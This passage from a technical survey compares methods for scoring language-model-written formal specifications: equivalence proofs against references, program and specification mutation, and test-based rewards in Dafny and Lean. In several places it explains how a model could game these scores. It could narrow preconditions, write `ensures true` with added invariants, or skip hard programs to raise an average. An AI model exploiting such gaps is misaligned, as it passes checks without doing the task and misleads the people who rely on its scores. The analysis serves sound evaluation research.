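Checking the reverse implication also catches specifications that are too strict. Suppose a task asks for the position of the largest element in an array and accepts any such position if there are ties. A specification that requires the first one implies the reference and passes the one-way check, but it would reject a correct program that returns the last one. The reverse implication correctly fails. But if the model is describing a given program that always returns the first position, the extra detail is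 accurate, and an equivalence check penalizes the model for including it. The reverse implication therefore helps most when the specification comes from a task description.

A failed proof doesn't show that two specifications differ. Sun and colleagues give two postconditions that both require a value to occur exactly once in an array, but Dafny could not prove them equivalent without help. Small changes of wording can also affect Dafny's result. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, describe a program whose precondition required every member of a list of queries to be a valid index. Dafny reported an error until they rewrote the clause, without changing its meaning, to range over positions in the list. Showing that two specifications differ requires an input and output that one allows and the other rejects. A check can end with a proof, a counterexample or neither, and a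 pass-or-fail score counts both of the last two as failures.

### Clover: code, specification and description

Clover compares code, its preconditions and postconditions, and a docstring, which is a short English description of what the code does. It checks each pair in both directions, for a total of six checks. One is ordinary verification. In the other five, GPT-4 writes one item from another, and Clover compares the result with the existing version. For instance, given the description "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a", GPT-4 writes new preconditions and postconditions, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the old ones. Clover compares two pieces of code by running them on five inputs, and two descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same thing.

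Sun and colleagues tested this on 60 textbook-level programs and on four altered versions of each, all of which still passed Dafny. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs with one attempt per check and 52 with ten. No altered version passed all six checks.

Sun and colleagues weakened only the specification in 60 cases. Regenerating the specification from the description and using Dafny to try to prove the two versions equivalent exposed all 60, while regenerating the code from the weakened specification exposed 26. GPT-4 could often guess what the function was for and write the right code anyway, even though Sun and colleagues had replaced the function names with meaningless ones. This kind of reconstruction test works only if the model doesn't fill in what the specification leaves out, and a better model may well fill in more.

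### A hidden human reference

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's second attempt with a specification written by a person. The benchmark has 161 programming problems in Lean, adapted from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The model reads each problem in English, writes a specification without seeing the human one, and then has to prove the two equivalent. Next, it writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the human specification, so writing an easy specification of its own doesn't help. The human specifications are logical statements that Lean cannot simply execute, which prevents the model from copying an algorithm out of them.

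In 2025, no system given ten minutes per problem solved more than one of CLEVER's 161 problems from start to finish, and none proved equivalence for more than three. Thakur and colleagues found that the equivalence proofs were consistently longer than the proofs about programs.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the exercise with agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. In the first run, the agents proved equivalence for 59, 49 and 34 problems respectively. But by the agents' own assessment, 147, 136 and 121 of their specifications were valid readings of the problem. (Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's output for soundness, but nobody independently graded every specification.)

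Proof search explains little of this gap, since only four of Claude's 102 failures were timeouts. Claude attributed 66 of the other 98 to the reference specification alone, nine to its own specification and one to both. It judged the two specifications in the remaining 22 to be different but defensible readings of the English.

Claude was mostly right about the references. The full audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161. Sosso and colleagues sent their findings to the CLEVER team, which accepted all of them. People had spent about 25 minutes writing each reference and another 15 reviewing it.

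Correcting the references would not remove the defensible readings. In a second run, with writing guidelines and test cases added to the prompt, Claude matched the reference on 56 problems. Sosso and colleagues then asked it to write several specifications for each of the other 105, covering all admissible readings. It wrote 290, of which only 15 matched the reference, and those covered 11 problems. Of the 22 different readings in Claude's first run, 15 were stronger than the reference, often because the reference did not cover invalid inputs. Re:Form's one-way check would have accepted those 15. GPT-5.4 had 12 weaker readings and four stronger ones, so the one-way check would have helped it less.

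VERINA, the Lean benchmark by Ye and colleagues, also compares each specification with an expert's, on 189 problems. It scores the implication in each direction separately. A language model first tries to prove each implication. According to Sosso and colleagues, this is rarely conclusive, and the benchmark then falls back on its test suites and on property-based testing, which automatically generates many inputs and looks for a violation.

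The fallback to testing solves part of the failed-proof problem. If testing finds an output that the generated specification allows and the expert's rejects, the generated specification does not imply the expert's, and no further proof attempt is needed. If testing finds no such output, the specifications may still differ on an untested input. VERINA therefore risks crediting some wrong specifications to avoid rejecting correct ones whose proofs are hard to find. Testing does not help when the expert's specification is wrong, because it still measures agreement with that specification.

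### A specification and its own code

VeriEquivBench uses no reference. Its 2,389 problems come mostly from LeetCode, and the model writes both the code and the specification from the English description. The "equivalence score" measures whether the two can be proved to match, or S = P in the earlier notation.

Ordinary verification checks that the method's result satisfies the postcondition. To check that no other result does, Zeng and colleagues generate a small test method. In their example, a method returns the larger of two integers, `a` and `b`, and its only postcondition is that the result is at least `a`. The test picks an arbitrary number, assumes that it satisfies the postcondition, then calls the method and asserts that the result equals that number. If `a` is 3 and `b` is 5, the method returns 5, but 100 also satisfies the postcondition. Dafny therefore rejects the assertion,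 and the specification gets no score.

Because the test calls the method, Dafny can reason about the result only from the method's specification, which guarantees only that the result is at least `a`. If the test passes, the specification permits just one result for each input. Ordinary verification shows that the code's result satisfies the specification, so together the two checks prove that the code and the specification agree.

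However, they agree only on inputs that the precondition permits. Zeng and colleagues assume the preconditions as well as the postconditions in the test, so as they describe it, a specification with `requires false` would pass both halves. The strong candidate for Max would also earn the score if the model added `requires a.Length > 0`, which removes the only input on which it was incomplete. Training on this score would therefore reward a model for narrowing its preconditions.

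Many specifications that people had treated as correct fail the test. The pass rate was 76% in the DafnySynthesis dataset, 61% in Clover's own benchmark and 43% in DafnyBench. Zeng and colleagues examined 14 failures among 50 expert-written programs in DafnySynthesis and found that 12 had postconditions that were too weak. They repaired eight and improved two more that still failed, so some of the failures probably reflect hard proofs.

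### Two agents reading the same text

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had two models separately formalize the same eligibility criteria from 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or body mass index. One model, the Specifier, extracts the numerical limits and turns them into a Dafny predicate. The other, the Implementer, extracts the limits again from the original text and writes a method that decides whether a patient is eligible. It receives the names and types of the Specifier's variables but not the limits. Dafny then tries to prove that the method and the predicate give the same answer for all values.

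In a first version of the experiment, both models received the same list of limits, already extracted from the text. Dafny verified 50 of 52 documents on the first attempt. Maji concluded that the models had had no opportunity to disagree. The table shows the results when each model had to read the text itself, excluding documents where a model produced unusable output.

| Specifier / Implementer | Agreement | One model missed a limit | Contradiction |
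|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini / GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano / GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini / GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna / GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Even two copies of one model disagreed on about 40% of the documents. Some disagreements were over whether a limit was inclusive, but others were much worse. For one trial, one model wrote that patients must be at least 18 and the other wrote that they must be under 18. Agreement between the two copies also fell as the Specifier found more limits, from 78.6% of documents with one to three limits to 15.4% of those with eight or more.

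These figures reflect several effects. Maji told the Specifier to read literally and the Implementer to infer clinical intent, so the two copies of GPT-4.1-mini had slightly different tasks. The method's signature, which contains only the Specifier's variables, may also partly explain the large drop when the weaker model became the Implementer. If the Specifier misses a limit, the Implementer has no variable for it and the proof can still succeed, but the proof normally fails if the Implementer misses one.

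Two of the agreements were worthless for other reasons. In one, the Implementer's method called the Specifier's predicate, so the answers had to match. In the other, the agreed criteria contradicted each other, so no patient could satisfy them. As Sosso and colleagues point out, CLEVER's check shares this second weakness, because any two specifications that nothing can satisfy are equivalent, even if they were meant to express different requirements.

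### Agreement through a shared misreading

The main objection to equivalence checks is that two formalizations can agree because they contain the same mistake. If one model misreads a task and writes both the specification and the code, a proof that they match only confirms that the model was consistent.

In one example from VeriEquivBench, the task asked for the number of ways to arrange N players in a tournament bracket. The model wrote code that computes 2 to the power N - 1, which is the number of ways the matches could turn out, and a specification that requires the same value. The two are equivalent, but both solve the wrong problem. The code passed 85% of the unit tests, which had been generated along with it. On the benchmark's newly invented problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching code and specification, at 2.65%. Zeng and colleagues report that the matching pairs were often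 simplified programs that didn't do what the task asked.

Sun and colleagues concede that none of Clover's six checks can detect an edge case that the code, the specification and the description all miss. They report never seeing this happen, but their tests with planted errors could not have shown it, because they left out the category of programs in which all three items are altered. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each postcondition with an executable version and proves the two equivalent. Experts reviewed 300 of its problems and found nine in which both versions reflected the same misunderstanding.

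The usual response is to make the two formalizations more independent by using separate contexts, different models or a human reference hidden from the model. Some evidence supports each of these methods.

Maji's two versions of the experiment show that separate contexts reveal disagreements. They don't show whether the remaining agreements are correct, because Maji had no correct answers to compare them with. This also limits what we can learn from the mixed pairs about using different models. GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini agreed less often than two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, but nobody knows which pair's agreements were more often right.

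Clover offers better evidence, though on easy programs. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write both code and specification from a human-written description, with 20 attempts for each of the 60 programs. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 programs and never accepted an incorrect one. GPT-4 both made the mistakes and checked for them, so it could have missed errors by repeating them. The human-written description presumably helped, because it gave every check a reference that the model hadn't written.

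After the equivalence proof, Zeng and colleagues switch to different models. Grok-4 translates the specification back into English without seeing the task, and Claude 4 judges whether the translation matches the task. For the tournament problem, Grok-4 correctly described a count of match outcomes, and Claude scored the pair 5 out of 100. But the explanation printed with that score is about a ski resort's revenues, so it can't be a judgment of this problem. The translation step looks sound to me, but the example is poor evidence that the judge works.

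A hidden human reference gives the most independence, since the model's misreading can't have influenced it, but in CLEVER the reference itself was often wrong. Across all agents and runs, Sosso and colleagues obtained equivalence proofs for 73 problems, and 68 of those were among the 80 whose references and supporting definitions the audit had found sound. A match was therefore strong evidence that the model's specification was right, while a mismatch was weak evidence of an error, since the fault could easily be in the reference.

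### Equivalence proofs as a reward

None of these papers reports a training run that used a two-way equivalence proof as its reward. Zeng and colleagues came closest. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write specifications for given code, but used Re:Form's superiority score to reward it for improving on a deliberately weak specification. The model succeeded on 54% of the validation problems, but almost none of its specifications received the equivalence score. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on specifications written from problem statements, with a reward based on running test cases.

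The likely reason is that proofs would take a lot of compute and few rollouts would earn the reward, though this is an inference and no paper tests it. With so few rewards, most GRPO groups would give the model nothing to learn from. In Lean, every rollout would also need its own proof search. Wang and colleagues say they use tests because proofs are resource-intensive.

The results of Sosso and colleagues weaken that explanation, since their agents rarely failed for lack of a proof. But each proof took a session with a capable agent, and a training run needs many thousands of rollouts. Faster provers also wouldn't remove the other difficulty, which is that with CLEVER's references as they stood, a model would often have lost its reward for a correct specification.

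Dafny differs because its solver is automatic and Re:Form already ran implication proofs during training. Adding the reverse implication would have been simple, but the model would then have lost its reward whenever it improved on Claude's reference.

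## Mutated programs and mutated specifications as a measure of strength

An equivalence check needs a second specification as a reference, and the audit found arguable errors in about half of CLEVER's reference specifications. Mutation testing avoids this problem because it needs no reference. Software engineers use it to judge test suites by making many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate change, and counting how many of these mutants the tests catch. A specification can take the place of the tests. If a mutant behaves wrongly and still verifies, the specification is too weak to exclude that fault.

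A related method mutates the specification and leaves the program unchanged. If a stronger version of the specification still verifies, the program satisfies a property that the original did not require. Let P be the set of behaviours the program produces and S the set the specification allows. A faulty mutant of the program produces some behaviours outside P, and a good specification excludes them from S too. A mutated specification allows a different set S′, and the aim is to find an S′ that excludes part of S but still contains all of P.

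### Faulty versions of Max

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that makes 32 kinds of change to Dafny programs and runs the verifier on each mutant with the original specification. Most of the changes come from mutation tools for other languages. Others, such as swapping two neighbouring statements, come from 1,475 commits that seemed to fix bugs in public Dafny projects.

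The specification in Amaral and colleagues' first example allows an empty result, as does the shared-elements specification that Lahiri examined. Deleting the `if` block that adds elements makes the method always return an empty list, and Dafny still verifies it. They repair the specification by turning an implication into an equivalence, and they have to add a loop invariant so that Dafny can prove the stronger version.

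The table covers five changes to Max. Each candidate has only the invariants it needs for the original program, including the one that keeps `i` between 1 and the length.

| Change to Max | Wrong result | Vacuous | Weak | Strong | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] < m` | 1 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| `m := a[i]` becomes `m := a[i] + 1` | 4 for [1, 3] | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
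| `return -1` becomes `return 0` | 0 for the empty array | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] >= m` | none | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `var i := 1` becomes `var i := 0` | none | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The weak candidate accepts the mutant that adds one to the stored maximum, because the result is still at least as large as every element. The strong candidate rejects it because the mutant returns 4 for [1, 3], and 4 is not an element of that array. Only the complete candidate specifies what Max returns for an empty array, so it is the only one that rejects a change to that value.

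Replacing `>` with `>=` has no effect on the output, because when `a[i]` equals `m`, the mutant assigns to `m` the value it already has. This is an equivalent mutant, and no specification should reject it. If it were counted as a missed fault, even a perfect specification would score below 100%. No algorithm can recognize every equivalent mutant, so people filter them with tests and heuristics or inspect the survivors by hand.

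Amaral and colleagues ran their tool on 794 programs and examined 284 surviving mutants. They found five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code. Several survivors can point to the same weak specification, so these figures don't show how many of the 284 were equivalent. A surviving mutant suggests that a specification may be weak, but someone has to check whether it is.

### Failed proofs that count as detected faults

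The last row of the table is a measurement error. Starting the loop at 0 makes Max compare `a[0]` with itself, which doesn't change the result. But the old invariant requires `i` to be at least 1, so Dafny rejects the mutant under all four candidates, and even `ensures true` is counted as detecting a fault.

A model could exploit this by writing `ensures true` and adding all the invariants of the complete candidate. Dafny would then also reject the first two mutants in the table, because they break the invariants. The vacuous specification would catch two of the three real faults, as many as the strong one. Amaral and colleagues count invariants as part of the specification, so these rejections are legitimate for their purposes, but the postcondition is still useless to the method's callers.

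Termination checking causes a similar problem. If a mutation makes the loop skip the line that increases its counter, Dafny cannot prove that the loop ends, so it rejects the mutant regardless of the postcondition.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these failures matter for the completeness score of FormalBench, a benchmark of Java methods with specifications in the Java Modeling Language (JML). The score is the share of mutants that fail verification. Across 55 specifications, only 27% of those failures occurred because the postcondition rejected the mutant. Another 32% were timeouts, and 40% were other verification failures in the mutated code. For one method, `ensures true` scored 0.09.

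The score nevertheless ranked the 55 specifications quite well. Its rank correlation with human ratings of completeness was 0.72, compared with 0.45 for the postcondition score that Misu and colleagues propose. But nobody had optimized those specifications for the FormalBench score, so the correlation might not hold for specifications from a model trained to raise that score.

Running the mutants avoids the problem. Huang and colleagues turn a specification into a function that checks whether it allows a given input and output. One can run a mutant and pass its input and output to this function. This requires no proof, so the invariants don't affect the result. The version of Max that starts at 0 returns the right result on every array, so every true specification accepts it.

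However, execution covers only the inputs that someone runs. The mutant that adds one returns the correct answer for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], because it stores 5 when it reaches the 4 and the final 5 is not greater than that. A test on this array alone would miss the fault, but a test on [1, 3] would reveal it. Some specifications also can't be executed at all, such as those that quantify over infinitely many values.

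### Stronger versions of the specification

Mutating specifications came earlier in Dafny. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, start from a program that already verifies, change one operator or variable in its specification at a time, and put each version through three checks:

1. If the original postcondition implies the new one, the tool discards the new one, because the proof was bound to go through.
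2. If the change has made the specification vacuous, the tool discards it too.
3. The tool then runs the full proof again with whatever remains.

A version that passes the third check is evidence that the code does more than its specification requires. The tool arranges these versions by strength and shows the developer the strongest ones. For preconditions, it reverses the first check and looks for weaker versions, since a specification is more useful if it covers more inputs.

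On Max, mutating the specification exposes one of the weak candidate's two defects. Changing `requires a.Length > 0` to `requires a.Length >= 0` admits the empty array, and the method still verifies, so the original precondition was stricter than necessary. The other defect is that the specification never states that `m` is an element of the array, and no change to a single operator in `m >= a[k]` produces that statement. Mutating the program does expose this defect, as the second row of the table shows. Mutating a specification can only alter existing clauses, but the defect in a weak specification is usually a missing clause.

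Goldweber and colleagues chose to mutate specifications because they are shorter than programs and because a verifier can often determine which of two specifications is stronger, which lets the tool discard uninformative mutants automatically. The tool cannot determine whether a specification was left weaker on purpose. For example, a specification may deliberately allow the code to return any position of the largest element, and a stronger version that verifies is then a false alarm. The tool can also miss a stronger specification that the program satisfies if proving it requires an invariant that the old proof lacks.

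IronSpec uncovered ten specification bugs in six real verified systems. According to Amaral and colleagues, mutation accounted for two of them. Five came from a much simpler check, which looks for outputs that no postcondition mentions and postconditions that ignore the input.

### Filtering training data with mutants

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) makes the most direct use of program mutants in training. Its system, SpecCoder, trains models to insert assertions at important points inside a Python program, such as a check that a list is sorted before a loop merges its entries. These intermediate specifications resemble Dafny's proof annotations more than its preconditions and postconditions, but Python evaluates them while the program runs, and nothing proves them.

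Le-Anh and colleagues start with human solutions to programming exercises and keep those that pass a suite of more than 30 tests. They then prompt a language model for plausible one-line bugs in each statement. They keep a mutant only if it passes at least one test and fails at least one. This removes mutants that look equivalent to the original, as well as programs so broken that any assertion would catch them.

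A teacher model then writes assertions for the correct solution and revises them over several turns, using the results of running them. Each assertion gets two scores. Its correctness is the share of tests on which it holds every time the program reaches it:

$$\mathrm{Corr} = \frac{\text{tests that reach the assertion and never violate it}}{\text{tests that reach the assertion}}$$

An assertion's completeness is the share of eligible mutants on which it fails at least once. A mutant is eligible only if its runs reach the assertion and its changed line comes before the assertion, because an assertion can't detect a bug that happens later.

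Each assertion must score at least 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 for completeness. An assertion with no eligible mutants needs only the correctness score, but at least one assertion per program must have eligible mutants. The accepted programs become two kinds of SFT examples: the model either receives a program and adds only the assertions, or receives the problem statement and writes both the code and the assertions. Some examples of the first kind pair a mutated program with the correct solution's assertions, which teaches the model to describe what the code should do even when the code is wrong.

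Le-Anh and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5-Coder models on HumanExec, a set of 150 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Each cell gives the score before and after training, in percent.

| Model | Correctness, inside the program | Completeness, inside the program | Correctness, postconditions | Completeness, postconditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 27.9 / 43.5 | 17.1 / 78.2 | 53.6 / 53.9 | 31.6 / 69.8 |
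| 14B | 52.3 / 64.7 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 58.1 / 64.8 | 19.0 / 66.4 |
| 32B | 63.1 / 81.0 | 26.4 / 68.4 | 77.0 / 90.5 | 23.9 / 45.6 |

The models learned to write strong assertions more readily than correct ones. Every assertion in the training data held on every test that reached it, yet the trained 7B model's inline assertions averaged only 44% correctness. In one printed example, a program that adds up the digits of N in every base from 2 to N - 1, the untrained model wrote comments in English, while SpecCoder wrote an assertion that recomputes the whole sum. That assertion is about as strong as an assertion can be, but it essentially repeats the program.

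The effect on human-written bugs was smaller. When the 32B model had the assertions as evidence, the correlation between its verdicts on program correctness and the truth rose from 0.39 to 0.49. Its first-attempt repair rate rose only from 26.1% to 28.3%.

Le-Anh and colleagues do not ablate the filter. They compare each trained model with the same model before training, not with one trained on the teacher's unfiltered assertions, so the gains could come largely from seeing many well-formed examples. The size of the gain in completeness suggests that the mutants helped, but only a run with a lower threshold could show how much.

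### What mutation scores show about current models

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models, the newest from late 2025, on 164 Python exercises from HumanEval. Each model read the task description and a correct program and wrote a specification for the proof assistant Rocq. Yang and colleagues then mutated the correct programs, ran the mutants and kept ten incorrect outputs for each exercise. The test uses only inputs and outputs, so loop invariants cannot distort it.

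A specification passes if a language model can prove that it accepts all the correct examples (about 756 per exercise) and cannot prove that it accepts any of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest pass rate, at 28.05% of the exercises, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest, at 1.22%.

These figures understate how many specifications were good. Yang and colleagues also had experts write a specification for each of the 164 exercises, and the best prover, again Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved all the correct examples for only 50 of them (30.49%). If the same prover checked the models' specifications, as the study's design implies, Gemini's 46 passes are close to the experts' 50. A pass is therefore much better evidence about a specification than a failure.

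### Separating precondition faults from postcondition faults

A single score also does not show which clause is at fault. Misu and colleagues give the example of a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The specification's precondition is too strong because it excludes some characters that the method handles correctly, and its postcondition is too weak because it requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter. Removing the precondition fixes the first fault but raises the FormalBench score only from 0.36 to 0.39.

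Spec-Harness replaces this number with four scores:

| Score | What the specification should do | Fault that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| PostCorr | accept correct outputs | wrong postcondition |
| PostComp | reject wrong outputs | weak postcondition |
| PreCorr | admit inputs on which the method works | overly strong precondition |
| PreComp | exclude inputs on which the method fails | weak precondition |

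To compute them, Spec-Harness discards the method's body and fixes one concrete input and, for the postcondition, one output. The wrong outputs are correct ones with a small change, such as a number that is off by one. The verifier then tries to prove that the specification accepts the fixed values and, separately, that it rejects them. If both attempts fail, the case doesn't count, so a timeout is no longer treated as a detected fault.

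Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 specifications that had passed the verifier. Only 35.6% reached 0.75 on both PostCorr and PostComp, and 22.7% had no postcondition at all. Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and deletes whatever the verifier refutes, had the highest verification rate, 94% on one benchmark. But the verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulated. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, which PreCorr detects.

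The four scores are still approximations. With a threshold of 0.75 for both postcondition scores, they agreed with two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications. Most disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs, which this threshold doesn't cover.

Misu and colleagues also gave the scores to coding agents as feedback while the agents worked. On one benchmark, the share of tasks where OpenAI's Codex wrote an adequate specification rose from 60% to 75%, measured on tests it had not seen. Anthropic's Claude Code improved from 52% to 62%, but its verification rate fell from 86% to 74%. Re:Form's subset reward also lowered the verification rate.

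### Averages that leave out the failures

FormalBench averages completeness only over specifications that verify. *KBSPEC* (Wang and Sun, 2026) points out that a system can raise this average by succeeding only on easy programs. It adds a second average, over all programs, in which a program without a verified specification scores zero. The paper's system, KBSpec, gives the model a growing collection of advice drawn from earlier successes and repairs, without changing its weights. The table shows the results with GPT-5.2, in percent.

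| Method | Verified | Completeness among verified | Completeness over all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10.7 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| SpecGen, an earlier system | 41.6 | 64.0 | 26.7 |
| KBSpec | 74.0 | 52.1 | 38.5 |

The ranking reverses when only verified specifications are counted. The plain prompt then looks best, although it produces nothing usable for nine programs out of ten. In an extreme case that Misu and colleagues cite from FormalBench's own results, a model had a completeness of 100% although only 0.1% of its specifications were verified. If a training reward averaged completeness over verified specifications alone, a model could improve its score by failing to produce verified specifications for hard programs.

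The average over all programs also has a weakness, because weak specifications still add to it. KBSpec produced 148 specifications with a completeness below 0.25 and 177 with a completeness of at least 0.75, while SpecGen produced 50 and 157. Most of KBSpec's lead therefore comes from mediocre specifications for programs on which SpecGen failed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how useful a mediocre specification is. Wang and Sun report the whole distribution, which is more informative than either average.

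### Mutants as a reinforcement-learning reward

None of these projects used mutated programs as a reinforcement-learning reward. Le-Anh and colleagues used them to filter SFT data, and the others used them to evaluate specifications or to alert developers. Huang and colleagues use the closest reward, but they leave the program as it is, change its outputs and reward a specification for rejecting the changed ones.

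One likely reason is the amount of computation required. FormalBench makes 33 mutants of the case-swapping method, so a reward based on verification would need 33 additional verifier runs for every rollout. The model could also earn this reward by adding invariants and leaving the postcondition empty. Running the mutants in advance and storing their wrong outputs would remove both problems, because training would only have to check each new specification against stored values. Yang and colleagues already collect their wrong outputs this way, but use them only for evaluation.

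## VeriSpecGen and AuXSpec: testing specifications written from a problem statement

Two projects with specifications written in Lean do use wrong outputs in training. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) built VeriSpecGen, which writes a specification, tests it and repairs it. They then fine-tuned smaller models on records of its runs. In AuXSpec, Wang and colleagues made test results part of a reinforcement-learning reward.

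In both projects, the model reads an English problem statement and, unlike in Re:Form, sees no code. A reference solution hidden from the model supplies the correct outputs. If the model misreads the task, its specification can conflict with those outputs and fail a test. The score is therefore intent-relative, with the reference solution representing what the task's author intended.

The reference program has to be correct. Programming-contest problems come with human solutions and stored tests, which help ensure this. But when Ye and colleagues evaluated VeriSpecGen on the VERINA benchmark, a language model wrote the reference program, which could contain the same misreading of the problem as the specification.

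A reference solution also returns only one answer, so if a task accepts several, a test might label a correct output as wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore admitted problems from contest sites only if they had a single accepted answer, which excludes tasks such as finding any position of the largest element.

### Turning a test into a statement to prove

Lahiri tests specifications that can't be run by having the verifier prove something about one concrete case. This method is now called symbolic specification testing.

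One test for the method that finds the elements shared by two arrays gives it [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] and expects [4, 5]. Lahiri replaces the method's body with code that fixes the arrays to these values and sets the result to [4, 5]. If Dafny verifies the new method, the specification accepts the correct output. As in Spec-Harness, the check doesn't use the original program.

The tool then changes the output in up to five ways and runs Dafny on each version. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs for which verification fails. `ensures true` scores 0. The specification that human reviewers had marked as strong scores 0.6, because Dafny still verifies it with the altered outputs `[4]` and `[5]`.

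This treats a failed proof as a rejection, although a failed proof normally means "unknown". Lahiri defends this on the grounds that the tool tries altered outputs only after Dafny has verified the specification on all the correct ones. The proofs for a correct output and its altered version differ in a single value, so a failure probably comes from that value. On 64 Dafny specifications, the scores mostly agreed with the human labels, with strong specifications above 0.66 and weak ones below. The evaluation also found mistakes in the tests, including one test that gave 25 as the cube of 5.

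But the tool could handle only those 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. Parsing problems caused many of the omissions, and some proofs about concrete values were also hard. Dafny has to unfold a recursive function once per element to count the true entries of an array, and it limits how far it will unfold. It also has to find a divisor to confirm that a number isn't prime.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates agents that write Verus specifications, is stricter about rejection. Verus must prove that the postcondition accepts each correct output and separately prove that it rejects each wrong one. It must do the same for the precondition with valid and invalid inputs. According to Wang and colleagues, the evaluation falls back on execution when the verifier is inconclusive.

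### VeriSpecGen: tests tied to requirements

VeriSpecGen begins by having a language model split the problem statement into requirements that can each be tested separately. For "find the most frequent element", these are that the input is not empty, that no element occurs more often than the result, and a rule for ties. The model then proposes inputs for each requirement, the reference solution supplies the correct outputs, and the model alters some of those outputs to violate the requirement. Each test becomes a Lean statement:

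| Test | What Lean has to prove |
|---|---|
| Valid input x with correct output y | Pre(x) ∧ Post(x, y) |
| Invalid input x | ¬Pre(x) |
| Valid input x with wrong output y′ | Pre(x) ∧ ¬Post(x, y′) |

These statements catch both kinds of vacuous specification. `ensures true` fails every wrong-output test. `requires false` fails every test on a valid input, because the first and third statements include the precondition. A model also loses credit if it excludes an awkward input that some test uses. VeriEquivBench's equivalence score lacked this protection.

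Lean's proof automation has two minutes to prove or refute each statement. If it does neither, a language model judges whether the specification passes that test, so a specification can pass some tests without a proof.

When a test fails, VeriSpecGen looks up the requirement that the test checks and prompts the model to repair the corresponding clause. In the paper's example, the first specification accepts the wrong answer when two elements are equally frequent, and the repair changes only the tie-breaking clause. Once every test passes, the model tries to write new tests that break the specification.

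Linking the tests to requirements mattered more than the tests alone. The table gives the percentage of VERINA problems with a specification that passed the benchmark's own tests.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| Repair from the model's own criticism | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Repair from test results, not linked to requirements | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

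Unlinked test results made the weaker model worse than a single attempt did. Presumably it rewrote parts of the specification that had been correct.

For training data, Ye and colleagues ran VeriSpecGen with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 11,981 contest problems. It produced a specification that passed for 6,842 of them. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on three versions of this material and tested each model with one attempt per problem:

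| Training data | Examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.7 | 29.4 |
| Finished specifications only | 6,842 | 9.5 | 30.4 |
| All steps, including writing tests | 343,827 | 22.8 | 43.5 |
| All steps except writing tests | 121,531 | 30.3 | 47.6 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model needs examples of the intermediate steps, such as extracting requirements and repairing clauses. This is plausible, but the set with those steps also has about 18 times as many examples as the set with specifications alone, which could explain the difference. The comparison between the two larger sets is cleaner because the smaller of them led to better specifications, which can't be explained by having more examples.

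### AuXSpec: a postcondition in two forms

A separate proof for every test would be slow in reinforcement learning, where each training step scores hundreds of rollouts. Wang and colleagues avoid this by asking for two versions of the postcondition. The declarative version defines what a correct output is. The executable version is a function that Lean can run on an input and an output, and a theorem states that the two versions agree on every valid input. Once someone has proved the theorem, running the executable version on a test also shows whether the output satisfies the declarative version.

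One problem gives an array of 0s, 1s and 2s and asks how many of its subsequences consist of at least one 0, then at least one 1, then at least one 2. The answer is taken modulo 10⁹ + 7. For [0, 1, 2, 2] it is 3, because a subsequence can end with either 2 or with both. Here are the two postconditions, with shortened names:

```
-- declarative
def special_spec (input : List Int) (result : Nat) : Prop :=
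  ∃ C : Finset (Finset Nat),
    result = C.card % (10^9 + 7) ∧
    ∀ S : Finset Nat, S ∈ C ↔ IsSpecial input S

-- executable
def special_check (input : List Int) (result : Nat) : Bool :=
  result == ((Finset.range input.length).powerset.filter
    (fun S => isSpecialSet input S)).card % (10^9 + 7)
```

The first requires that there be a collection C containing exactly the sets of positions that pick out a special subsequence, and that the result be the size of C. Lean can't run it, because S ranges over all finite sets of natural numbers. The second checks every subset of the array's positions and counts those that pick out a special subsequence. This takes 2ⁿ steps for an array of length n, which is fine for an array of four numbers.

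Lean could derive the executable version from the declarative one for 35.5% of the problems in the project's LeetCode dataset, so those versions agree automatically. The rest need a proof that the two versions agree, with a median length of 112 lines. In the cases where Wang and colleagues kept usage records, a language-model agent took a median of about eight minutes per proof.

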